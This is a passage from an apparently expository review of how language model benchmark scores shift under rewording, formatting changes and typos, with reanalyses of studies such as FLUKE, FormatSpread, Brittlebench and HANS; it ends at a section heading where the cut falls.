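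Even if all the rewrites were valid, a small drop in accuracy after changes to sentence structure would be hard to interpret. A model that understands grammar well should give the same answer to an active sentence and its passive version, but so should a model that ignores grammar and answers from keywords, because the keywords stay the same. MMLU questions have also been public since 2020, so a model that had memorised their wording could lose accuracy when synonyms replace the original words, even if it understands the synonyms well.

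### How far the rankings moved

Kostić and colleagues also conclude that leaderboards are unstable on complex tasks. The 23 models form 253 pairs. If no models tie, a rank correlation of 0.87 means that about 16 pairs swapped order, and 0.98 means that two or three did. The ranking was less stable on SQuAD and AMEGA than on MMLU, but most pairs kept their order.

The models that changed places often had nearly equal scores originally. On SQuAD, for example, replacing words with synonyms moved GPT-4.1-Nano from 8th place to 12th. The models originally in 8th to 12th place all scored between 93.7 and 94.1 on semantic similarity, the measure used for that ranking. Those scores were too close to support such a precise ranking even before the words were changed.

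Test size probably also contributes to the difference in stability. One answer that goes from right to wrong lowers the exact-match score on SQuAD by 0.1 points, but accuracy on MMLU by only 0.006 points. Kostić and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the tasks. They could have separated that from test size by ranking the models on 1,000 questions drawn at random from MMLU. They also don't report rerunning the original questions, so it isn't clear how many pairs of models would have swapped ranks without any rewording.

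### Model size

On MMLU, larger models lost more points when words were replaced with synonyms. Kostić and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 between this drop in score and the logarithm of model size, and of 0.72 for syntactic changes. They conclude that larger models are less robust on this benchmark.

But a model that starts near chance has little accuracy to lose. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is:

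k + 0.25 × (1 − k) = 0.25 + 0.75k

If a model can answer a share k of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, its accuracy is 25% plus 0.75k. If rewording then makes it guess on a share d of the questions it could answer, its accuracy falls by 0.75kd. A model with a higher k therefore has a larger drop even when d is the same. Dividing the drop by 0.75k, the original accuracy above 25%, gives d. The table lists d for eight open-weight models. These values are calculated from the published scores and do not appear in the paper.

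| Model | Original accuracy | Drop, synonyms | Share of above-chance accuracy lost, synonyms | Share lost, syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-1b | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20% | 6% |
| gemma-3-4b | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18% | 4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21% | 6% |
| gemma-3-27b | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% | 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1 | 9.7 | 16% | 4% |
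| Qwen3-235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% | 3% |

GPT-OSS-120b lost 9.7 of its 61.1 points above chance, and gemma-3-1b lost 2.7 of its 13.8. The larger model lost more points but a smaller share of its above-chance score.

The same reversal appears across the 14 open-weight models whose names include their size and whose scores were clearly above chance. Log size has a correlation of 0.73 with the drop in points and −0.74 with the share of accuracy lost. These figures exclude gemma-3-270m, which scored 13.3%, and Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 25.7%. Neither had any real accuracy to lose, and their nearly unchanged scores contribute to the original trend.

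The formula is a simplification because it treats every guess as blind, and models often narrow a question down to two options first. Factors other than size also matter, since the two 4-billion-parameter models in the table differ by about as much as the smallest and largest do. Still, the MMLU results no longer support the claim that larger models are more fragile. The rescaled trend also agrees with the other two benchmarks, where Kostić and colleagues found that synonyms lowered larger models' scores less (correlations of −0.47 on SQuAD and −0.67 on AMEGA).

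### Smaller edits with human checks

*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 kinds of edit, from misspellings to dialect, on six tasks. GPT-4o made the edits, usually to one word or one construction, and a program discarded any that changed too much text. For the four classification tasks, up to four annotators then checked whether each remaining edit was correct and fluent. They accepted 76% of the passives and 75% of the word replacements. About 100 edited items remained for each kind of edit on each task.

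They measure the share of items on which a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This is like the flip rate but ignores a switch between two wrong answers. If an edit changes the correct answer, as negation often does, the model has to change its answer too to stay right. For finding names in a text, they measure the average change in each item's score.

The table averages the results of the five large models in the study, which were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1.

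| Task | Misspelling | Word replaced | Active to passive | Casual style | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving pronouns | 4.5 | 11.6 | 19.6 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Finding names | 6.4 | 6.6 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| Spotting contradictions in dialogue | 4.0 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 28.2 |
| Judging sentiment | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 16.9 |
| School mathematics | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 12.8 |
| Following instructions | 5.8 | 8.3 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 23.2 |

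Passives changed more results than word replacements on five of the six tasks, the opposite of what happened on MMLU. Most of these differences are only a point or two, too small to be meaningful with about 100 items per test. The word replacements include broader terms, idioms and invented words as well as synonyms, which should, if anything, make them more disruptive. There is therefore no sign that small word changes do several times more harm than small structural changes.

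Pronouns are the clear exception. In "The sniper shot the terrorist because he was a bad guy", a model must decide whether "he" is the sniper or the terrorist. The passive version, "The terrorist was shot by the sniper because he was a bad guy", reverses the order of the two candidates and makes the terrorist the subject. GPT-4o's result changed on 26% of such items and GPT-5's on 9.5%. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because people also tend to link a pronoun to the subject of the sentence. Annotators chose new labels for some of the edited items, but the published figures on relabeling do not cover passives.

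This result is not visible in the study's overall averages. Otmakhova and colleagues report an average of 4.3% for GPT-4o on passives, which matches the mean of its scores on dialogue, sentiment and mathematics alone. That average leaves out pronouns, names and instructions, the three tasks on which GPT-4o was most sensitive to passives.

Another of their tests swaps two people's roles, so that "Bob sued Bill" becomes "Bill sued Bob". This changes the meaning but not the words, so a model that relies only on keywords should fail. On the dialogue task, the swap changed the five models' results on 15% of items on average, compared with 5% for passives. The models therefore seem to miss some structural changes that affect meaning, which their low sensitivity to passives alone could not show.

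Negation was the most disruptive edit in every row. After edits such as changing "are on varsity" to "are not on varsity", models on the mathematics task often failed to account for the changed condition, which Otmakhova and colleagues regard as a sign of memorisation. Similarly, replacing a word with its antonym in a yes-or-no question, such as "open" with "closed", should reverse the answer. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (2026) found many open and commercial models particularly vulnerable to such substitutions. Failing to update an answer is a different fault from changing it without reason, so neither result should be averaged with results for meaning-preserving edits.

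Sampling noise may also have inflated some of the figures. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 ran at temperature 1 and the other three models at 0, and the study has no reruns of the original items. On the name-finding task, DeepSeek R1's score changed by at least 8.2 points under every kind of edit, including the mildest, while Llama's smallest change was 1.0 points. The finding that reasoning models are less robust on this task could therefore be partly due to the difference in temperature.

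On size, Otmakhova and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 on the mathematics problems.

| Edit | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word replaced | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Active to passive | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Negation | 22 | 17 | 18 |

The 8-billion-parameter model was clearly the least stable under ordinary rewording. The difference between the two larger models is within the margin of error, so these results don't show that the largest model is less stable than the middle one. Size helped much less with negation. Telling GPT-5 which edit had been made to the text did not help consistently either.

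### Grammatical changes to one open-weight model

Gao, Wang and Ding (2026), in *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, tested Qwen-2.5-7B on 1,000 items from CLOTH, a set of teacher-written fill-in-the-gap questions. They switched sentences between active and passive, inserted relative clauses ("the book, which was old, …") and moved phrases of time or place, changes meant to keep the correct answer the same. Accuracy fell from 76.21% to 72.34%, and the model gave the same answer to both versions of 91.90% of the questions.

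The flip rate is therefore 8.1%, about twice the accuracy drop of 3.9 points. In the most balanced split that fits these figures, the model changed about 60 right answers to wrong ones and about 21 wrong answers to right ones. McNemar's statistic for that split is around 19, far above the 3.84 needed for significance, and any other split that fits would give a higher value. The accuracy drop is larger than Qwen3-4B's 1.7-point drop from syntactic changes on MMLU, but the models, questions and edits all differ.

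No people checked these rewrites, but another result in the paper provides an indirect check. Gao and colleagues also trained a version of the model that receives a parser's diagram of each sentence's grammatical structure. It scored 81.68% on the original questions and 80.42% on the altered ones, and its answer stayed the same for 98.27% of the questions. No model could have done that well if many of the rewrites had destroyed the information needed to answer. Most of the original model's losses therefore look like real sensitivity to sentence structure. The rewrites may still have made some questions harder to read, and nobody measured their effect on people.

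*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) compared how models and people handle an invented verb, "blorked", after learning it only in the active voice. In the models' training sentences, white things always blorked red things. No known English verb follows this pattern, so the models could not borrow the grammar of a similar verb. After training, the models were less accurate on passive sentences with the verb than on active ones. People who learned the verb from active sentences showed no such difference, and the data favoured a statistical model of their answers with no effect of voice by about 16 to 1.

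Models may therefore handle a word less well in a construction where they have rarely or never seen it. That could explain some of the drop in performance when sentences are reworded in the passive, although common verbs appear many times in both voices in ordinary training data. Models can also learn to associate sentence patterns with particular topics, and a new structure could then mislead them even when every word is familiar.

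## Formatting, spacing and typing errors

A tester can change a prompt's capitalization, option symbols or line breaks without changing any words. Typing errors alter the words, but readers can usually tell what was meant. Some of the largest accuracy gaps in robustness research come from such edits. In many of these cases, the model probably failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could read, which is a different problem from misunderstanding the question.

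### Random prompt formats

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduces FormatSpread, a program that estimates how much a model's accuracy depends on prompt layout. It builds formats by varying the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the separator after each label, the spacing between fields, and the style of the option symbols, such as (A) or [II]. The words in the labels never change, and the instruction always refers to the option symbols in use, so two formats for the same task differ only in appearance. FormatSpread also excludes combinations that people would be unlikely to write.

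Testing hundreds of formats on every item would be expensive, so FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling, a method for concentrating tests on the most promising candidates. For each format, it keeps a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy:

Beta(α + right answers so far, β + wrong answers so far)

The starting values α and β express what the tester assumes before any tests. If both are 1, a format with 20 right answers out of 30 has an estimated accuracy of 21/32, or 66%. In each round, the program draws a random value from every format's distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates its counts. It uses half of its budget to look for the best format and the other half to look for the worst.

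Sclar and colleagues varied the prompt format on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the worked examples and their order fixed. With LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. Across models and tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 points. Sampling noise alone could produce a gap of up to about 4.5 points with ten formats and 1,000 items, but it can't explain the larger gaps. On a fifth of the tasks, the gap was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 test. Gaps persisted with larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning. For GPT-3.5, the median gap over 320 formats was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

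The formats' scores correlated only weakly between models, so a format that suited one model often did not suit another. This undermines the usual practice of giving every model the same format to make a comparison fair. When one of two LLaMA-2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under another format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so someone who tested only one of the formats would have had good statistical evidence for the wrong general conclusion. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores over several plausible formats.

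*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the single character that separates the worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points.

### GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3

In *When Punctuation Matters* (August 2025), Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues repeated this kind of test on newer models, mainly to compare methods for reducing the sensitivity. They tested eight small open-weight models on 52 tasks, then two much larger models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on ten of those tasks. The table shows results for the ten tasks, in percentage points.

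| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation between formats | Gap between best and worst format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 | 5.8 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The two large models were far more stable on average, although their gaps still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. If these tests used ten formats and 1,000 items per task, as the main experiment did, sampling noise could account for all of GPT-4.1's average gap. GPT-4.1 was more stable than DeepSeek V3 but much less accurate, so the more accurate model isn't always the more stable one.

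Seleznyov and colleagues take the results as a sign that scale improves robustness, but their own comparison of scoring methods suggests another reason for part of the difference. They scored the small models both by whether the generated text exactly matched the correct answer after minor clean-up and by the probability of each option. The next table gives the standard deviation across formats, averaged over all 52 tasks.

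| Model | Generated text | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5.5 | 4.5 |

All eight models were less stable when they had to write the answer. Sclar and colleagues also found larger gaps between formats when they scored models by matching the generated text. Gemma's preference among the options hardly depended on the format, so most of its instability must come from how it wrote the answer. This would still be a serious problem for a company whose software reads the model's output, but the remedy would be a clearer output format or software that accepts more variation.

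The small models' figures in the ten-task comparison are closer to those from scoring generated text than to those from scoring probabilities. When scored by probability, Qwen 2.5 7B had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, close to DeepSeek V3's 1.5, though on a different set of tasks. Much of the larger models' advantage may therefore come from reliably answering in the expected form.

### Fifteen edits and eight models

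*Brittlebench*, which Romanou and colleagues released in March 2026 and revised in October, tests newer models on a wider range of edits, with 15 edits in four groups.

| Group | Edits |
|---|---|
| Word level | Typos, deleted function words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words, split words |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the beginning and end |
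| Added context | A persona, an emotional plea, an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrase | Changed words, changed sentence structure, free rewording |

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature zero and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. For each group of edits, they report the accuracy drop from the most damaging edit, averaged over the six benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the published results for each edit and does not appear in the paper itself. It averages the edits within each group, then averages the four groups.

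| Model | Word level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average, worst edits | Average, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 | 2.1 |
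| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 | 4.5 |

Averaging over all edits instead of taking the worst ones reduces Claude's drop from 2.58 points to 1.0 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 11.45 to 4.5. Taking the worst edit inflates the drop, as best-to-worst gaps do, and the word-level group has six edits to choose from while the others have three each. The choice of measure also changes which models look fragile. GPT-5 has the fourth-largest drop by worst edits but the second-largest over all edits, because nearly every edit except padding lowered its score by a few points.

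The most damaging edit varies by model. Claude's 6.49-point drop came from runs of extra spaces, while GPT-5's 9.32-point drop came from typos. Typos lowered Claude's accuracy by 4.28 points. Where every edit in a group raised accuracy, the published drop is close to zero and does not show the gain. Llama 3.1 8B gained between 1.8 and 3.2 points from each kind of paraphrase.

Adding quotation marks around the prompt caused the largest drop in the table, lowering Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. With worked examples in the prompt, the same edit lowered it from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing among four or five options would give 20% to 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a letter that the program could extract. The prompt required the answer inside a special tag, and the quotation marks may have led the model to omit the tag.

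### Whether the edits were fair

Romanou and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether edited questions kept the information needed to answer them. They checked the four edits most likely to change a question: typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 examined 100 examples of each edit from each benchmark and found that only 5 of the 2,400 had lost necessary information. Those five included edits that damaged mathematical notation, scientific constants or phrases such as "greater than".

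Three experts also checked a smaller sample, and they seem to have been stricter than the judge. Their raw agreement was 89.2%. Whenever two of them disagreed about whether an edit had damaged a question, at least one must have marked it as damaged, so together they flagged at least a tenth of the sample. Their disagreements could be about borderline cases, but the judge's figure of 99.8% is probably too high for these edits. If 5% of the questions became unanswerable, a model that scores about 79%, as Claude does, would lose nearly 3 points by guessing on them, more than half of its loss from typos.

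The check also didn't measure how well people answer questions in which about half of the words may contain typos. The word-level drops are therefore good evidence that heavy noise lowers scores, but weaker evidence that the models have a fault that people don't share.

### Paraphrases and combined edits

Paraphrases did little harm to seven of the eight models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may really be robust to free rewording, or that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. Kostić and colleagues found that synonyms lowered Llama 3.3 70B's MMLU score by 9.3 points, but in Brittlebench, paraphrases that changed the words lowered the same model's score by only 0.8 points on average. The benchmarks differ, but Kostić and colleagues also reworded the answer options, while Romanou and colleagues describe paraphrasing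 the question. This strengthens the suspicion that rewording the options caused much of the larger drop.

GPT-5 is the exception, losing 4.6 to 5.7 points from the three kinds of paraphrase. It also lost 4.0 points from an added persona, 4.1 from an emotional plea and 3.7 from spaces around punctuation. The losses are similar even though the edits are very different, so they could have a common cause, such as a change in how often the program could extract an answer, but a single run per condition is not enough to tell.

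Real prompts may contain several kinds of noise at once. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits in sequence to MMLU prompts for Qwen3-8B. Combining edits usually made the drop in accuracy larger, up to about 45 points for some pairs, and the order of the edits mattered. Accuracy also fell steadily as typos increased for the two larger models they tested, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B. Adding more spaces or line breaks around the prompt made little difference, but adding more quotation marks caused sharper drops.

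Word-level edits cut scores to nearly zero on HumanEval, a programming benchmark in which models complete short functions. Qwen3-32B fell from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models often copied the errors into their code, for example by writing "numbe r" for "number", which stops a program from running. These scores are a poor measure of programming ability because a HumanEval prompt contains the first lines of the function, so an edit there can break the program whatever the model writes next. The validity check also left out HumanEval, since it covered only multiple-choice questions.

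On school mathematics problems, padding lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.1% to 20.5%, but added context raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 53.8% to 65.6%. Since the added context was irrelevant to the problems, this gain suggests that the original prompt suited Llama poorly.

### How often rankings changed

Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models, but not the commercial ones, on each task before and after each edit. The order changed in 63% of cases, including those where only two models with almost equal scores swapped places.

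Spearman's rank correlation gives a better idea of how much the order changed. For n models without ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here d is the number of places a model moved. With six models, swapping one pair of neighbours gives a correlation of 0.94, and swapping first with second, third with fourth, and fifth with sixth gives 0.83. Without worked examples in the prompt, most edits gave an average correlation between 0.80 and 0.91, equivalent to a few swaps between neighbours. Only padding with quotation marks (0.67) or line breaks (0.63) reordered the models more. With worked examples, those two edits gave 0.74, and every edit to the words themselves gave at least 0.93.

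A typical edit is unlikely to move a weak model above a strong one, but it can easily reverse a narrow lead. Rerunning the unedited benchmarks would show how many of these reversals happen without any edits.

### Separating hard questions from unstable answers

A model can give a mixture of right and wrong answers because some questions are too hard for it or because its answers change with the wording. Romanou and colleagues separate these by splitting the variance of its scores. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let pᵢ be the average score on item i across all variants, and let p be the average over everything. The distance of any score from the overall average has two parts:

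Y − p = (Y − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − p)

Squaring this and averaging over all the answers gives the total variance. The cross term, 2(Y − pᵢ)(pᵢ − p), averages to zero because the distances Y − pᵢ add up to zero for each item. For scores of 0 and 1, the variance within item i is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so:

total variance = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The (pᵢ − p)² term measures how much items differ in difficulty, and the pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) term measures how much scores vary between versions of the same item. In this invented example, a model answers four items in four versions each.

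| Item | Scores | pᵢ | (pᵢ − p)² | pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1111 | 1.00 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 1110 | 0.75 | 0.035 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 1100 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0000 | 0 | 0.316 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5625 | 0.137 | 0.109 |

The total variance is 0.137 + 0.109 = 0.246. The prompt share, which Romanou and colleagues call the brittleness score, is 0.109/0.246, or 0.44.

That share is an upper bound because each variant was run only once. Suppose the model has a 75% chance of answering item 2 correctly and a 50% chance on item 3, whichever variant it gets. One run of each variant could then easily produce the scores in the table, even though the wording has no effect. With several runs per variant, a tester could separate the effect of wording from sampling noise, as Cox and colleagues did. Romanou and colleagues assume that the variance between runs is close to zero under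 nearly deterministic settings, but they acknowledge their figure includes any that remains, particularly for models they could reach only through an interface.

Edits reportedly accounted for about half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares depend on the set of edits, since harsher edits would raise them. The shares also leave out changes from one wrong answer to another.

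A stable model can have a high prompt share. Suppose another model scores 1111 on three items and 1110 on the fourth. It gave one wrong answer out of 16, while the model in the table gave seven. But its total variance is only 0.059, of which 0.047 is variance within the fourth item, so its prompt share is 80%. The share rises when the items differ little in difficulty for the model, even if its answers rarely change. The variance within items does reflect this model's greater stability, at 0.047 compared with 0.109 for the model in the table.

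The same problem affects comparisons between benchmarks. More than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA came from the edits. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that many models now have similar knowledge of the material. That may be true of MMLU, but GPQA is much harder, and a model that guesses will also change its answers with almost any edit. The high share on GPQA could equally come from questions that the weaker models can't answer.

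### Whether written reasoning helps

Romanou and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They ran this test on Claude Opus 4.5, using inputs with typos, deleted function words and extra spaces.

| | Original questions | Edited questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 |
| With written reasoning | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 |

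Written reasoning reduced the drop in Claude's accuracy by 0.41 points, from 2.79 to 2.38. The paper calls this a 17% reduction, but that figure comes from dividing by 2.38. Dividing by the original 2.79 gives 15%. The benefit looks smaller still when measured by the relative increase in errors. Claude made fewer errors with written reasoning on both the original and edited questions, but the edits increased its error rate by about a third either way, from 8.00% to 10.79% without reasoning and from 6.98% to 9.36% with it.

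These drops are all smaller than those in the main results, where the same three edits lowered Claude's score by 4.3, 4.6 and 6.5 points. The reasoning analysis leaves out questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer, and it may weight the benchmarks differently. Some of Claude's losses in the main results could therefore come from answers the program failed to read.

A GPT-5 judge rated the written reasoning about 2 points out of 100 lower on edited questions, and gave higher ratings to reasoning that led to correct answers. Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps when the edits leave it intact. But the judge's instructions included the correct answer, so it may have rated reasoning more highly for reaching that answer, despite being told to ignore whether the model was right.

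### Why a small edit can change the output

Tokenisation is part of the explanation, because extra spaces can break up familiar tokens just as typos do. Brittlebench's published settings give each character a 10% chance of being followed by up to ten spaces. If that includes letters inside words, it would break about a third of five-letter words. This could explain why runs of spaces lowered Claude's score by 6.5 points, while spaces around punctuation lowered it by only 0.2. But quotation marks at the ends of a prompt leave almost all of the question's tokens unchanged, so broken words can't explain why they lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16 points.

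Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, describe mathematically how such a change reaches the output. At each layer, a model represents the prompt as a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which the later layers compute the next token's probability. If a small edit changes the hidden state by Δh, then:

change in log P(answer) ≈ g · Δh

The gradient, g, lists how strongly the log-probability responds to a small change in each number. The dot product multiplies each entry of g by the matching entry of Δh and adds up the results. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the model as a straight line close to the original prompt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lists' lengths:

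|g · Δh| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

In the insulin example, the model gave C a probability of 0.44 and A 0.41. If the bound is 0.1, an edit could move the probability of C anywhere between 0.44 × e⁻⁰·¹ = 0.40 and 0.44 × e⁰·¹ = 0.49. At the lower end, C would be less likely than A, and the model's answer would change.

The bound is only an upper limit, so a large change in the hidden state can leave the answer unchanged. If g is (0.3, 0) and Δh is (0, 10), the bound is 3 but the actual effect is zero, because the edit changed only the second component, which doesn't influence the answer.

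Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates with the same meaning. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of equivalent prompts grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas the layers of an image classifier mostly moved pictures of the same class closer together.

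The contrast is less clear than it looks. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every list to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 shows they didn't do this for the language models. Hidden states in language models usually get longer from layer to layer, so the distance between two of them can grow even as their directions become more similar. A distance that large also makes the straight-line approximation less reliable, because it holds only for small changes. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors.

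Other results fit the account better. Within each model family, models with a higher average bound also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. In Qwen1.5-4B, typos moved the hidden state the most, followed by changes in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing words with synonyms. The open-weight models in Brittlebench likewise lost 7 to 9 points from typos and at most about 1 point from paraphrases. When Liu and Chu forced the hidden states of two prompts to match at one layer, sensitivity fell, as expected, since the later layers compute the output from those states.

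Liu and Chu also found that, in nearly all the models, the prompt template explained more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. The template didn't necessarily have more influence on which answer the model chose, because a template that ends with "Answer:" can raise the scores of all four letters by the same amount without changing their order.

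## Sentence patterns that models learn to associate with a subject

If most training sentences of a certain form are about one subject, a model may use the form as a clue to the answer. This is a spurious correlation, which *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes as reliance on a feature that predicts the answer in training but has no causal connection to the task.

Much of the early evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) trained a small model on the hypotheses alone, and the model reached 61.6% accuracy, even though the task should be impossible without the premise. Always giving the same label would score 33.3%. With both sentences,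 the model reached 89.4%.

### Shortcuts in inference tasks

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts based on sentence structure. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model can identify this entailment by parsing the passive, or by applying the rule that a sentence entails anything made up of its own words. The rule fails for "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but reverses who paid whom.

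The table gives one example of each of three shortcuts failing. It also shows how many examples in MNLI, a widely used training set, support or contradict each one. Some MNLI examples count toward more than one shortcut.

| Assume that a sentence entails | Where this fails | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything made up of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
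| Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| Any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

The word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer for 89% of the counted examples, so a model gains little in training by learning anything better.

McCoy and colleagues then built HANS, a test in which the shortcuts give the wrong answer on half of the items. They trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, one of the strongest language models of the time. All four were nearly always right on items where the shortcuts worked, but usually less than 10% accurate on items where they failed. Guessing would give 50%. BERT wrongly labelled every pair like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor" as entailment.

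People also found the test harder than MNLI, but they did not make the same errors as the models. Crowd workers correctly answered 75% of the items where the shortcuts worked and 77% of those where the shortcuts failed.

Most of the failure came from the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS, about 8% of the size of MNLI, most of the models did very well on the test. The improvement did not always extend to sentence types missing from the added examples. In one trial, they left out the passive premises that do entail their hypotheses, and BERT got every such item wrong. It had probably learned another shortcut from the remaining passives, that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

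### Sentence patterns as clues to the subject

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) looked for a related tendency in large instruction-tuned models. It studied syntactic templates, which are frequent sequences of parts of speech. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) gives the example of article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. Both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" fit this template, although they share only the word "a".

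Shaib and colleagues call a template spuriously predictive in a domain, or subject area, when it is significantly more frequent there than in the dataset as a whole. Bayes' rule shows how much such a template reveals about the subject:

P(subject | template) = P(template | subject) × P(subject) / P(template)

Suppose 5% of training questions are about geography. If a template appears in 20% of the geography questions but only 2% of all questions, then half of the questions with that template are about geography (0.20 × 0.05 / 0.02 = 0.5). A model trained on these questions can use the template alone to raise the probability of geography from 5% to 50%.

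Using such a clue is a problem only when the model follows it even though the words indicate something else. Shaib and colleagues test for this by writing each prompt in five versions.

| Version | Example | Sentence pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Kept | Kept |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Kept | Kept |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Kept | Broken |
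| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Kept | Broken |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Changed | Kept |

A model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" may be relying on the sentence pattern, associating Paris with France, or treating the odd words as mistakes, as a person might. Shaib and colleagues compare results in the subject's usual pattern (in-domain) with results in a pattern from another subject (cross-domain), because these explanations should produce different sets of scores.

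| What the model has learned | In-domain scores | Cross-domain scores |
|---|---|---|
| The task itself | High for exact, synonym and paraphrase, low for the rest | The same |
| Pairs of entities, such as Paris and France | High for all five | High for all five |
| The exact prompts | High for exact only | Not needed to identify this fault |
| A link between certain words and the subject | High for exact and synonym, low for antonym and disfluent | Low |
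| A link between the sentence pattern and the subject | High for exact, synonym, antonym and disfluent | Much lower |

A model that has learned nothing scores low in every condition. A model that has memorised entities and a model that relies on syntax both score high on nonsense inputs, but only the one that relies on syntax should score much lower when the sentence pattern changes.

### Training a model on one pattern per kind of fact

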